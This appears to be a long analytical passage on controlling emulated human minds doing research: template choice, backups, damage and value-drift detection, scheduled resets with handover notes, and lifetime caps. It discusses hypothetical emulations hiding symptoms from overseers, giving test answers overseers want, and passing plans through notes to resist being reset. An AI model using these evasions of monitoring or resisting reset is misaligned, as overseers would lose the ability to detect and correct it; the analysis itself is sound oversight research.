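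Employers might not select for stability. Hanson expects competition to lead to the thousand most productive clans earning most wages, with members about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. He expects them to be smart, determined, extraverted, conscientious and low in neuroticism. In the Antarctic data, the men who did well were also low in neuroticism, but they tended to be low in extraversion and conscientiousness too. A template that succeeded in the market might therefore be a poor choice for long isolation.

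Competition would select for some kinds of stability by eliminating templates that broke down during a job. But most emulations in Hanson's scenario are temporary copies that end after a short task. If no copy ran for twenty years, a tendency to break down after that long would not hurt employers, and it would only appear when someone used the same template for longer work. Competition also wouldn't select against value drift that didn't reduce output.

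Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, objects on a more basic level that not even the best human is a safe template for a mind with superhuman abilities. People have self-interested desires, and he thinks even a very moral person might become an autocrat if given enough power. His evidence is mainly the history of autocrats, which he admits may be a biased sample. He also demands complete selflessness, which is more than a supervised research job requires. But he identifies a real gap in the selection process, because hardly any candidate has held great power. Overseers could let test copies believe they had acquired it, though this would be hard to do convincingly.

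### Using several templates

The usual way to guard against a shared weakness is to emulate several people. Feygin and colleagues recommend this partly because the public would more readily accept emulations that resembled them, and because the donors could support each other. They also want a team of safety researchers so that one rogue emulation would do less damage.

Suppose each template has an independent 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault that disables all its copies. A workforce of a million copies of one template has a 1 per cent chance of losing every copy. If the workforce instead has 100,000 copies of each of ten templates, the chance of losing all the copies of at least one template rises to 9.6 per cent, but the chance of losing more than half the workforce falls to about one in five billion.

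Ten templates are much safer than one if the danger is that work will stop, but more dangerous if a single bad group could release something catastrophic on its own. Overseers could deal with this by requiring copies of two or three different templates to agree before any irreversible action. This would also protect against theft. Someone who stole a saved state could practise manipulating it in private, but would learn how to manipulate only one of the templates whose agreement was needed.

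Again, the ten templates might not fail independently. All would run on the same brain model, and if that model had a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault that disabled everybody, adding templates could not reduce the chance of losing them all below 0.1 per cent. The selection process might also make the ten people alike. A panel that wanted calm, agreeable, conflict-averse researchers could find ten of them in different countries, and all ten might give way to the same bully. Because the evidence for any one ideal temperament is so weak, overseers would do better to strictly exclude illness and then choose people who differ in temperament. Each template would need its own scan and thousand test runs.

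## Restoring an emulation from a backup after damage

Even a carefully chosen template could produce thousands of breakdowns a year if a million copies are running. The obvious repair is to restore a damaged copy from a backup made before the trouble began. Doctors can't do this for their patients, so there is no clinical record of how well it works. The closest experience comes from supercomputing, where operators routinely restart long calculations from saved states.

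Suppose an emulated mathematician running at *s* = 1,000 becomes convinced, after eight subjective years of work, that her colleagues are tampering with her proofs. The overseers have been saving her state at intervals. Once they notice the problem, they pause her and save her present state as evidence. They work out what is wrong and roughly when it started, then restart her from a state saved before then. If they know the cause, they change that too. She wakes up thinking it is year five or six, with no memory of her suspicions.

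Backups can also help with diagnosis. Hanson expects archived copies to clarify what an emulation knew and intended earlier. The overseers could start copies from several of the mathematician's saved states and ask each copy what she thought of her colleagues.

### Saving is easier than noticing

Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, which is every 0.3 calendar seconds at *s* = 1,000. At five-minute intervals, twenty subjective years would produce 2.1 million copies. Grace reports Hanson's middle estimate that storing one copy costs as much as running an emulation at a ten-billionth of human speed. Storing all 2.1 million would then cost about 0.02 per cent as much as running the emulation at human speed. At the expensive end of Hanson's range, storing them would cost twice as much as running at human speed, or 0.2 per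 cent as much as running at *s* = 1,000.

These ratios come from 2015 hardware prices, and nobody knows how large a saved state would be. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simple models need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each mouse neuron. If human neurons needed the same, one saved state would take 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, and a more detailed model would need more. If storage became too expensive, overseers could delete some of the older saves. If they kept every save from the past day, one per day from the past year and one per year from before that, a twenty-year project would have fewer than 700 saved states.

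Frequent saving doesn't help much if the overseers are slow to notice a fault. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analyses computer faults that corrupt a calculation without stopping it. On average, each fault wastes half the interval between saves, plus the time until somebody notices and the time to restart. If overseers take six months to notice a breakdown, they lose about six and a half months of work if they save monthly, and about six months if they save every five minutes.

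By the same analysis, the best interval between saves is about √(2*C*μ) + *C*, where *C* is the time one save takes and *μ* is the average time between faults. The delay in noticing a fault doesn't affect this interval. If a save interrupted the emulation for one subjective second and faults came every ten years, the best interval would be about seven hours. Saving every five minutes is therefore more often than the work requires, although the extra saved states might help the overseers find out when a fault began.

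### How overseers might notice

Tests for damage to an emulation would probably be based on the tests that originally showed it was a good copy. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that the equations describe the real thing well enough. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard criteria for either. They want emulations tested on behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as on predicting brain activity.

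In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose a large set of tests covering neuron firing patterns, planning puzzles, language, social understanding and personal memories. The emulation should match the original person rather than score well, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic too. They recommend testing immediately after the upload, because leaving a biological body could itself change someone's personality, needs and goals. Those first results would be the natural baseline for later checks. But a healthy emulation ought to change over twenty years, and there is no standard for how much.

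Cognitive and psychiatric tests would catch confusion, memory loss and many delusions, but they may miss changes in character, as they can in people with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia. This disease alters personality, judgement and empathy, and *Mapping the clinical correlates of brain hypoperfusion in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that these changes often come before significant cognitive decline. The review *Frontotemporal dementias* says that patients may score normally on standard tests of memory, language, attention and visual-spatial ability, and that doctors may misdiagnose them with depression or a personality disorder. Newer tests of emotion, social understanding and complex decisions are more sensitive.

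*A Modified Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* compared 86 such patients with 43 healthy people. Questionnaires about behaviour separated the two groups best. A test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes also separated them well, while the Stroop task, a test of attention that Linssen and Koene include in their set, was less effective. The questionnaires had an advantage because doctors diagnose this disease largely from behaviour. Even so, an emulation could plausibly do well on puzzles while becoming callous.

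Value drift could be harder to detect than this dementia, because it can happen without any disease. An emulation that had slowly stopped caring about people outside might still have normal empathy for its friends and give the answers it knew the overseers wanted. Linssen and Koene point out that test designers can check for inconsistent or exaggerated answers, but a clever emulation could keep its answers consistent. They consider even a comprehensive set of tests "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion" for fidelity.

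**Comparison with a fresh copy** is better suited to slow change. The overseers start a copy from the original saved state, ask both emulations the same questions and count the disagreements. Suppose there are 200 yes-or-no questions, two fresh copies disagree on about 20 of them by chance, and an emulation's drift permanently changes two answers a year. The emulation would disagree with its own state from a year earlier on about 22 questions, which is well within normal variation, so overseers who made only that comparison each year might never notice the drift. After six years, it would disagree with a fresh copy on about 30, which is suspicious.

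*Human Minds are Fragile*, a forum post, describes how easily small physical changes alter people's values. One commenter argued in reply that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a wrong model soon makes wrong predictions. The same reasoning suggests that damage to an emulation would show when its answers are compared with its backup's, but only if the questions touch on what has changed. The comparison would also miss faults that both copies share, and it can't distinguish drift from learning.

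Companions see much more of an emulation than any examiner does. In frontotemporal dementia, relatives, friends and colleagues gradually notice the changes through problems at work and at home. But companions can miss changes they are also undergoing. They may also keep quiet because reporting a friend could lead the overseers to erase the friend's last two years, including everything they did together. The emulation has the same reason to hide its symptoms. A policy of restoring emulations at the first sign of damage could therefore make damage harder to detect.

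**Direct measures of the emulated brain** don't depend on anybody's honesty. Overseers could record every neuron's firing rate and look for unusual patterns or excessive synchrony. These measures would be most useful for finding faults in the model. Linssen and Koene explain, for example, that simulating in time steps that are too large can make neurons fire together artificially. If the pattern disappeared when overseers reran the same saved state with smaller steps, it would have come from an engineering fault.

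Overseers would learn much less about an emulation's values, because scientists generally can't tell what neural activity means. Early frontotemporal dementia may cause no obvious change on structural brain scans. Overseers would see far more detail than a scan shows, but ordinary learning also changes synapses all over the brain. A commenter under *Human Minds are Fragile* adds that researchers are still very poor at predicting how damage to a particular brain area will affect an individual.

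Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests examining copies of a saved state with a combination of psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Testing a spare copy keeps the working emulation from getting bored with the tests or learning the answers.

More testing brings more false alarms. Suppose overseers test an emulation every subjective month with a test that wrongly reports a problem 1 per cent of the time. Over twenty subjective years, they should expect an average of 2.4 false alarms and have a 91 per cent chance of at least one. If real breakdowns come every ten years on average, more than half the alarms will be false. Overseers should therefore confirm an alarm with a different kind of test before they erase anything.

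### Choosing the saved state

A recent backup preserves more of the emulation's skills and memories than an older one, but is more likely to contain the fault. Computer engineers face the same choice. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) shows that keeping the last two backups is enough if faults are always detected within one backup interval. With backups every five minutes, this would protect the mathematician only if someone noticed her paranoia within five minutes.

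For faults that can stay hidden longer, *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) proposes keeping a series of saves. The program restarts from the latest save and, if the fault is still there, tries earlier ones until it finds one without the fault. A failed attempt only delays a computer program, but it might put the mathematician through several more months of paranoia.

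The overseers could go straight to an older backup if they knew how long such faults usually stay hidden. Suppose the delay between a fault's start and its discovery is exponentially distributed with a mean of one subjective year. A backup made one year before discovery has a 37 per cent chance of already containing the fault. The chance falls to 14 per cent at two years and 5 per cent at three, so the overseers have to give up three years to be 95 per cent sure of a clean start. At *s* = 1,000, the mathematician can live those years again in 26 calendar hours.

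With a reliable test for the fault, they could search more efficiently by testing a state from the middle of her career, then one from the middle of whichever half contained the start of the fault, and so on. Twenty tests would find the last clean state among the 840,000 from her eight years of work. This only works if the fault began at a definite moment and the test can detect it immediately. Gradual drift has no last clean state, so the overseers would have to decide how much change to accept.

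Aupy and colleagues check a calculation immediately before saving it, so there is always a recent state known to be correct and no need to search for one. Overseers could similarly examine an emulation thoroughly once every subjective year and, if it passes, save its state as the one to return to. But the guarantee for computers assumes that the check finds every fault, and no test of an emulation would do that. A slowly drifting emulation might pass every year, leaving the overseers with a series of drifted states marked as healthy.

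Overseers can also choose when to save an emulation. To increase productivity, Shulman proposes saving an emulation regularly, identifying the state in which it works best, and taking new snapshots after it has learned something useful. This would also help with repairs. If the overseers saved the mathematician when she was rested and cheerful, after a year's training and before a stressful project, they could later restore her without losing the training.

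After a restore, the mathematician's proofs are still on file and she can read them, but she has lost her memory of finding them, including the approaches that failed and the intuitions she never wrote down. Somebody also has to check everything she produced after the fault began, because a person who thinks her colleagues are against her may have misjudged their corrections.

If the overseers restore only the mathematician, the colleagues she works closely with will remember three years of jokes, arguments and decisions that she doesn't. Programs that run on many processors avoid a similar mismatch by saving all their parts together, which keeps consistent records of the messages sent between them. Restoring the whole team together would keep their memories consistent too, but nine healthy people would lose three years of memories because one fell ill. Restoring only the person who is ill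 seems better for occasional breakdowns, though the gaps would become confusing if restores were frequent.

### A twenty-year project

To estimate how much backups help a long project, suppose that an emulation breaks down at random, once every ten subjective years on average, and that the risk stays constant over time. The chance of it running for *t* subjective years without a breakdown is then e^(−*t*/10). For a twenty-year project, this is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent.

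If there are no saves during the project, every breakdown sends the emulation back to the beginning. A formula from Aupy and colleagues gives the expected total time. If saving and restarting take no time, each stretch of work of length *w* between saves takes an average of

(10 + *d*)(e^(*w*/10) − 1) years,

where *d* is the average delay in noticing a breakdown. The table applies this to the whole project.

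| Saves during the project | Breakdowns noticed at once | Noticed after 1 year on average | Noticed after 5 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 years | 70 years | 96 years |
| Every 5 years | 26 years | 29 years | 39 years |
| Every year | 21 years | 23 years | 32 years |
| Every month | 20 years | 22 years | 30 years |
| Every 5 minutes | 20 years | 22 years | 30 years |

If the overseers notice breakdowns at once, yearly saves cut the expected time by two-thirds. Saving more often than that adds little, and noticing breakdowns sooner helps much more. Yearly saves also reduce the emulation's suffering. With immediate detection, it breaks down about twice on average, compared with more than six times without saves.

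The arithmetic is correct, but the failure rate is invented and the formula makes two optimistic assumptions. It assumes that the overseers always know which state is the last undamaged one, an assumption Aupy and colleagues criticise in earlier work. It also assumes that breakdowns are random, so a restored emulation is as likely as any other to get through the next year.

Suppose breakdowns come from accumulated experience instead, and a particular person always becomes too rigid to work after about fifteen years. Each time the overseers restored her to year fourteen, she would have about one more year before she broke down again. She could never finish a twenty-year project, no matter how often the overseers saved backups.

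### Relapse

Restoring works well for computers because many of their faults are accidents. If a stray particle flips a bit in memory, the program can return to its last good state, and the same bit probably won't flip again. But a programming mistake will cause the same failure when the program reaches that line again. Many psychological breakdowns are probably more like programming mistakes. If loneliness, an impossible task and a bullying colleague drove the mathematician to paranoia, restoring her from a backup returns her to the same conditions.

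An exact rerun would end in the same breakdown, and small differences might not prevent it. If each restart has a 70 per cent chance of ending in breakdown, the overseers will need more than three attempts on average to get one that succeeds. Someone who has recovered from depression often recognises the early signs the next time, but the restored mathematician can't, because she doesn't remember the earlier breakdowns.

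The overseers have to change something, and what to change depends on the cause. If the cause was in the emulation's surroundings, they could give her different work or colleagues. Most American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam didn't become addicted again after coming home, which gives this approach some support. But coming home separated them at once from the war, the cheap heroin and the friends who used it, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Overseers who changed everything together would have the same problem. They could start several restored copies and change a different thing for each, but some of those copies would probably break down.

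A fault in the brain model would be present in every saved state. Linssen and Koene warn that a cheap, low-fidelity emulation might make people prone to mental disorders, or even create disorders that don't exist in nature. Such a disorder would return after every restore until engineers corrected the model, which would itself be risky. Shulman expects that most experiments with altering emulation software to mimic drugs or brain surgery would leave emulations impaired or mentally ill. Engineers should therefore test any correction to the mathematician's model in long trials before she returns to work.

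The cause might also be her temperament. If so, changing her surroundings might only delay the next breakdown, and overseers might do better to give the job to a copy of someone else.

### Restoring or treating

The alternative is to treat the emulation as a doctor would treat a patient, with conversation, rest, changed circumstances and perhaps simulated drugs. If treatment works, she keeps her skills, her friendships and her memory of being ill. Remembering the illness may help her avoid a relapse, and people deciding whether to trust her may also care that her memory is unbroken. But treatment can fail, and even if she recovers, she may have to live with memories of terror or of things she did while ill.

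Treatment and reliving lost years both take subjective time, so they can be compared directly. If treatment would take one year and a safe restore would mean reliving three, treatment is faster, provided it works. With a biological therapist, the mathematician would have to slow to biological speed during sessions, and one hour per subjective week would cut her average speed-up from 1,000 to 144. An emulated therapist running at her speed would be more practical.

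Restoring seems the better choice when a breakdown is sudden, the overseers know when and why it began, and they can remove the cause. If a link failure isolates an emulation for what feels like a week, they can repair the link and restart the emulation from a state saved just before the failure. It would lose its memory of that week, which it probably wouldn't want to keep. Linssen and Koene imagine a more extreme case in which a computer virus tortures an emulation until somebody pays a ransom. Returning to a state from before the attack would spare the restored emulation the memory, although it would not undo the suffering. Restoring may also be the only practical choice when an emulation is too ill to take part in treatment.

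The case for treatment over restoration is stronger when the damage developed slowly, because the last clean backup might be ten years old and restoring it would erase much that was probably good. Treatment also makes more sense when the emulation has learned something from its illness, such as that it can't work without a close friend nearby.

Neither treatment nor restoration from a backup works well for value drift. A drifted emulation may see nothing wrong with itself and refuse treatment. Restoring it would return it to its earlier values, but if ordinary work caused the drift, the same work would probably cause it again. For this reason, Shulman suggests replacing copies after a limited time without waiting for symptoms.

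When it is unclear whether to treat an emulation or restore it from a backup, the overseers should usually try treatment first, because the backups will still be available if it fails. During treatment, an emulation that could do harm should do no important work. If the overseers restore a backup instead, they should keep a copy of the ill emulation. They might later find that they had misjudged the illness, or learn how to treat it, and they could then bring back the person who had lived through the years since the backup.

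## Resetting on a schedule and passing on notes

Restoring a backup is of little use against value drift that nobody has noticed. A scheduled reset returns an emulation to the same saved state at fixed intervals, even if it seems well, so no copy lives long enough to drift far. But the emulation forgets whatever it did in the last interval, so work that takes longer than one interval has to be carried forward in notes.

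### Three designs

Shulman's 2010 paper describes the simplest version. Overseers save an emulation and test copies of it until they have a clear picture of its loyalties. They then start one copy from that state for each post they need to fill. After a short period of work, they delete each copy and replace it with a fresh one from the same state. Shulman imagines an army, a bureaucracy and a police force staffed this way, perhaps with one copy for every other resident. He expects the copies to consent because they would belong to a "superorganism", his term for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The method would preserve bad aims as well as good ones, and he points out that such copies could enforce either a liberal constitution or permanent totalitarianism.

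Shulman does not explain how a copy would brief its replacement. This omission may not matter much for the jobs he has in mind, since a guard can work from a rulebook, but a researcher needs to know what happened yesterday.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a version for research in 2011. He would find an ethical and brilliant scientist, a "Gandhi-Einstein", and emulate them at very high speed with the mission of taking over the world and making it safe. The emulation would return to its initial state every subjective hour, which at *s* = 1,000 is every 3.6 seconds of real time. It could leave its successor any information, but only as a virtual book or library.

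QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) is a plan for giving a powerful AI system a goal. Leake and Persson, of the AI safety group Orthogonal, have written out the mathematics. A person generates a large block of random data, about a gigabyte in one informal account, which identifies that moment in history. The AI has to work out what the person would have written later if the block had contained a question instead, such as which goal the AI should pursue.

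The person in this imagined history can either give a final answer or ask to run the interval again with her notes as the new question. The next run starts from the same moment with the same person, who reads the notes and has the same two options. Only messages of a fixed length pass between runs. The AI might predict her answers without emulating her brain, but the design is still a series of resets. It also gives her better conditions than Armstrong's scientist, because she spends each interval in an ordinary world with a body and other people.

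### What a reset prevents

A reset emulation doesn't get bored with a long task because it doesn't remember its earlier work. It also has no time to become used to power, which was one of the main worries in the discussion of Armstrong's proposal. If minds grow inflexible with experience, as Hanson suggested, a reset emulation never accumulates enough experience for this to happen. Resets also protect against some faults in the brain model. If a badly modelled hormone takes a month to make an emulation depressed, a copy that lives for an hour will stay well. Resets don't help with faults that act within minutes, since every copy would suffer from them.

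All three designs assume that an emulation changes little within one interval. This is plausible for an hour, because thoughtful adults in calm surroundings rarely change their values in an afternoon. But that evidence comes from ordinary life, whereas Armstrong's scientist would spend each hour knowing that it had enormous power and would soon forget everything it was doing.

Someone replying to Armstrong pointed out that a refusal to be reset could emerge even if it was very unlikely at the start. An emulation running for a calendar year at *s* = 1,000 lives through nearly nine million hours, so if the chance of refusal were one in a million per hour, the overseers should expect about nine refusals. Each would end at the next reset, unless the copy had passed it on through the notes.

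Short intervals make testing easier. Overseers could run a million complete one-hour lives in ten calendar hours with 100 copies at *s* = 1,000. If none failed, the true failure rate would probably be below three in a million. But this result would apply only to copies that read the same notes as the tested ones, and the notes change every hour.

### The handover calculation

Another reply to Armstrong argued that each copy would need longer than the last to catch up, until no time was left for work. Suppose each one-hour cycle adds one minute of reading for the next. The first copy works for 60 minutes, the second for 59, and the sixtieth for one. The sixty-first spends its whole hour reading. Together, the copies work for 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 minutes, or 30.5 hours. At *s* = 1,000, work would stop in under four minutes of calendar time.

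Longer intervals between resets allow much more useful work. If an interval lasts *L* minutes and each cycle adds *r* minutes of reading, however long the interval is, the total useful time is about *L*²/(2*r*) minutes, so an interval ten times as long allows a hundred times as much work. It seems more realistic that the reading grows with the work, by a minute for every useful hour. The total can then never exceed 60 times the interval, because by that point the reading would fill the whole interval.

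| Working time between resets | Total useful time if each cycle adds a minute of reading | Total useful time if each useful hour adds a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30.5 hours | up to 60 hours |
| 10 hours | 3,000 hours | up to 600 hours |
| 40 hours | 48,000 hours | up to 2,400 hours |

On the more realistic assumption, an emulation that resets after every 40-hour working week could do at most 60 weeks' work on a project. One reply suggested a subjective week as a compromise, guessing that a personality would not change too much in that time.

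Overseers could instead cap the length of the notes. If reading them takes ten minutes and rewriting them takes five, every copy has 45 minutes of its hour left for work, and the project can go on indefinitely. But the notes then have to omit more each cycle. Ten minutes of reading is about 2,500 words, which after a thousand cycles is two and a half words for each earlier hour. Facts also get lost in repeated rewriting. A fact with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred, and almost no chance of surviving a thousand.

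A library with a good index is better, because each copy can look up only what it needs, though it still has to know that there is something to look up. The messages in QACI have room for such a library. A person can read about a thousandth of a gigabyte of text in ten hours, so a copy would run out of time long before the library ran out of space.

Notes also leave out tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but can't easily explain. A mathematician develops a feeling for which approaches are hopeless, and a manager learns when a colleague is bluffing. An emulation that resets every hour can't get better at anything that takes more than an hour to learn. Overseers could let it train for a year and use the trained state as the new starting point, but they would have to repeat their tests on that state, and the training might have changed its values.

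Hanson raised a related problem in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman. He expects much less innovation if every worker is a brief copy of one central version. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge into one mind with all their skills, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Overseers could keep a separate trained state for each speciality, but they would have to test each one separately.

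### Experiments with short turns

People have tried working in this way. Buck Shlegeris (2017) proposed a game called relay programming, in which each player works on a problem for ten minutes, then emails notes to the next. He suggested that the notes include a list of outstanding tasks, and that some players spend their turn condensing earlier notes. He guessed that building the visible part of an app this way would take less than twice as long as usual. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself, working ten minutes each, could translate a complicated sentence into idiomatic French, though he admitted that this would take him a long time anyway.

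The research organisation Ought ran the game between September and November 2018. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that 103 programmers volunteered. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, and started without having seen the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and would have taken one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

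The success rate was only 10 per cent, but the players spent just 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and only 25 of the problems had more than five people working on them. Players would probably have solved some of the others with a few more turns, and one attempt came within a hundred-millionth of the right answer. Ought also didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes Relay as an exploratory short-term project, and the results support only a tentative conclusion that inexperienced players are less efficient in a relay.

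The longest chain had 41 players and made substantial progress, but a one-line bug survived to the end because no player could find it in a ten-minute turn. One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending the entire turn reading. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

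Unlike these players, an emulation would know exactly what its successor will remember, so it could write in private shorthand and skip the background. But its successor would also be likely to overlook any bug that it missed. Armstrong's scientist would also have only an hour for problems that might take years, whereas the programmers had ten minutes for problems that take about an hour.

An experiment with video games went much better. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar games with two lives per game, then edited the message they had received and passed it on. In most games, the chains got as far as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives. The typical message grew from two sentences to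 six. When one player did badly, the message usually survived and the chain's performance recovered with the next player.

These games had simple rules that a player could often grasp in a life or two. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested AI agents on 56 small worlds, many of which took longer to work out. One agent played eight lives and remembered them all. For comparison, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. For four of the six AI models, the last agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four lives. For the other two, it did worse.

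To find the cause, Liu gave fresh agents the complete record of earlier lives. They did about as well as the agent that had lived them, so changing the agent was not the problem. Liu then kept the 300-character limit but let each writer consult the complete record. On the worlds with the largest losses, this recovered 70 and 82 per cent of the loss for the two strongest models. Most of the damage therefore came from summarising summaries. If a rule only becomes visible after several lives, no writer with one life and a short note sees enough to state it, and the clues are lost before anyone can combine them. Asking for better-organised notes hardly helped.

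AI agents are only an analogy for emulated people, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to AI agents, so overseers should probably keep the full record and write each summary from it. But an emulation with an hour to live can't read a thousand hours of records. Overseers could let one copy run for a month to read everything and write a new summary before it resets. That copy would have more time to drift than any other, and all its successors would read what it wrote.

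### Drift through the notes

The main weakness of scheduled resets is that they erase changes in the emulation's brain but not in the library. A reply to Armstrong described a scenario in which an emulation decides it doesn't like being reset and passes on a plan to prevent it. Each copy could add a step to the plan, even if none lived for more than an hour.

In a simple model, each copy drifts by the same small amount in the same direction during its own interval, and also picks up a fraction *a* of its predecessor's total drift by reading the notes. If *a* is below 1, the total settles at 1/(1 − *a*) times the drift of one interval. That is twice the drift of one interval if *a* is 0.5, and a hundred times if *a* is 0.99. If *a* is 1, the resets don't limit drift at all. Nobody has measured *a*, but it is presumably close to zero for a table of results and much higher for an essay about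 what the overseers really want.

Research on iterated learning, in which each learner sees only what the previous one produced, gives some reason to expect drift in a consistent direction. According to the theory that Liu cites, such a chain drifts away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expected. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) likewise notes that iterated learning can amplify individual biases. Some of these biases may cancel out in a chain of different people, but a chain of copies has the same biases at every step, so after a thousand cycles the library might reflect little besides one person's prejudices.

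The library would also be unusually persuasive. Its authors have the same mind as the reader, so they know exactly which arguments will work, and few people are suspicious of their own writing. The reader would have less than an hour to check what took a thousand hours to write.

Notes can pass on mistakes and do harm without anyone intending it. In Liu's chains, when a note from one of the two strongest models stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the mistake about half the time or more and corrected it in 16 to 20 per cent of cases. Even careful explanations can do harm. Goldhaber and Evans cite an experiment in which people passed on limited advice about using a tool. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too early. Notes that include an instruction to keep them are also more likely to survive.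 If one tired copy writes "never delete this warning about the overseers", later copies may keep it because they can't tell why it is there.

Leake, who proposed QACI, conceded that a strange idea might take over the chain of runs, and had no answer except that it seemed unlikely. Other people in the simulated world could also interfere. One critic imagined one of them building a hostile AI that takes control of the answer. In Leake and Persson's version, each answer carries a signature computed from the answer and the question. The signature ties the answer to the right question, but it can't show that the person who wrote it was sane, or free to write what she thought.

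### Filtering and review

The strictest filter would pass on only what a computer can check, such as formal proofs or code that has to pass a set of tests. This would keep out most persuasion, though comments in the code could still carry some. It would also keep out judgements about which problem matters, which results look suspicious and what to try next. A filter against changes of heart would stop a researcher from passing on a note that the whole project rests on a mistake, which might be their most valuable note.

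Shulman suggests a different restriction for inspectors who enforce treaties between rival states. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code. This suits an inspector who mainly needs to raise an alarm, but a sentence is too short to convey a half-finished theory.

Human reviewers would struggle to keep up with a fast emulation's notes. At *s* = 1,000, an emulation that writes a one-minute note every subjective hour produces one every 3.6 seconds. Reading them all would take 17 people at any given time, or about 70 full-time staff, for a single emulation. If the emulation instead paused while one person read each note, its average speed-up would fall from 1,000 to 57. Reviewers could check a random sample, but they could easily miss a bad note, and one in ten thousand might be enough to cause harm.

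Fast emulations could review the notes instead. They should be copies of people other than the worker, because whatever persuades the worker will probably persuade its own copies. But to judge whether a note is wise as well as harmless, they would have to read much of the library, which would expose them to the same influence and take nearly as much computing time as doing the work.

Resets allow an unusually well-controlled test of the library. Overseers could start two groups of copies from the same saved state, give one group the library and the other only the checked results, and ask both the same questions about values and loyalties. Any consistent difference would come from what the first group had read. As in other comparisons between copies, that difference might reflect learning or corruption, and notes written to deceive overseers might include instructions on how to answer.

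They could also run several chains from the same state, each with its own library, and compare the results. A strange belief that appeared in only one chain would probably be an accident of that chain's history, while one that appeared in all of them might be true or might come from a bias in the template.

As a last resort, overseers could occasionally throw away the library and let fresh copies start from the checked results. At *s* = 1,000, a thousand one-hour cycles take one calendar hour, so the lost time would be bearable. But the copies would never finish an idea that took more than a thousand hours to develop and that nobody could check along the way.

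## Limiting subjective lifetime and retiring copies to slow speeds

Under a runtime cap, an emulation keeps its memories for its whole working life, until the overseers stop it at a fixed subjective age and give its job to a fresh copy. This lets it build up experience, unlike an emulation that is reset every hour or week. The overseers can end the old copy or move it into slow retirement, where it goes on living at a much lower speed. The best-known argument for expecting old emulations to fail is Hanson's claim that minds become inflexible with experience, even if nothing damages them.

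### The analogy with old software

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson proposes that complex systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this in software, product designs, species, individual cells and the brains of animals and people. If he is right, an emulation that spent decades getting good at one kind of work would get steadily worse at learning other kinds, until younger emulations outcompeted it. In his book, Hanson expects this within a few subjective centuries. He told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that a useful career might last perhaps one century. In 1994 he suggested anything from a few hundred to a few thousand years. He has no measurements to support any of these estimates.

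His proposed mechanism depends on a distinction between architecture and content. Content is whatever people can add to a system or change without disturbing the rest, and architecture is everything else. Programmers can easily add a million words to a dictionary program, but if they originally assumed that every language has an alphabet, adding Chinese may mean rewriting most of it. The more content they have fitted to the old design, the harder the design is to change. Similarly, an old physicist might learn about a new particle in an afternoon but never get used to a new idea of what a particle is.

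*Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, by the computer scientist Lemire (2015), gives counterexamples. The Linux operating system began as a tool for one type of personal computer. By 2015 over 14,000 programmers had contributed more than 20 million lines to its core, and it ran much of the internet and formed the basis of Android phones. Lemire thinks this growth was possible because the code is modular, so a fault in the sound can be traced to a few thousand lines. He thinks the brain is modular too, since a stroke can blind someone without affecting their ability to walk. He also argues that accumulating memories need not slow a mind down, because people don't search all their memories whenever they face a new problem.

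In *Why Does Software Rot?* Hanson replies that systems like these grow large and old because their core architecture suits a stable problem and doesn't change. When the problem changes enough, programmers have to start again. This is reasonable, but it makes his hypothesis hard to test, since he can say of any old and successful program that its architecture suited its problem. Lemire suggests a better test, which is that if changes cause rot, heavily modified software should age faster than software that programmers rarely touch. He believes the opposite is true, but neither he nor Hanson measured it.

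A commenter in *Can you think of exceptions?*, a discussion of Hanson's post, distinguishes two problems. Years of changes may have spoiled a once-flexible design, or the design may never have been flexible enough for what people now want from it. The distinction matters for a cap on subjective lifetime because a fresh copy would be free of the damage done by experience but would still have all the limits of the original brain.

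Another commenter objects that a brain is much more like an artificial neural network than Linux. A half-finished change to a hand-written program usually breaks it, whereas a network changes in small steps and still works after each one, so it can learn a new task using what it already knows. But later experiments found that some networks gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks after learning many in succession, although researchers can prevent this by periodically resetting a few little-used units at random. If emulated brains have the same problem, there may be a repair that doesn't require replacing the whole mind, but nobody knows how to do it safely in a brain.

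### Experience without an ageing brain

Old people become less flexible, but their brains also deteriorate physically. Lemire lists lost neurons, missing hormones, inflammation and infection, and notes that about a third of people who reach 90 have dementia. An emulation would have none of these problems unless its builders simulated them.

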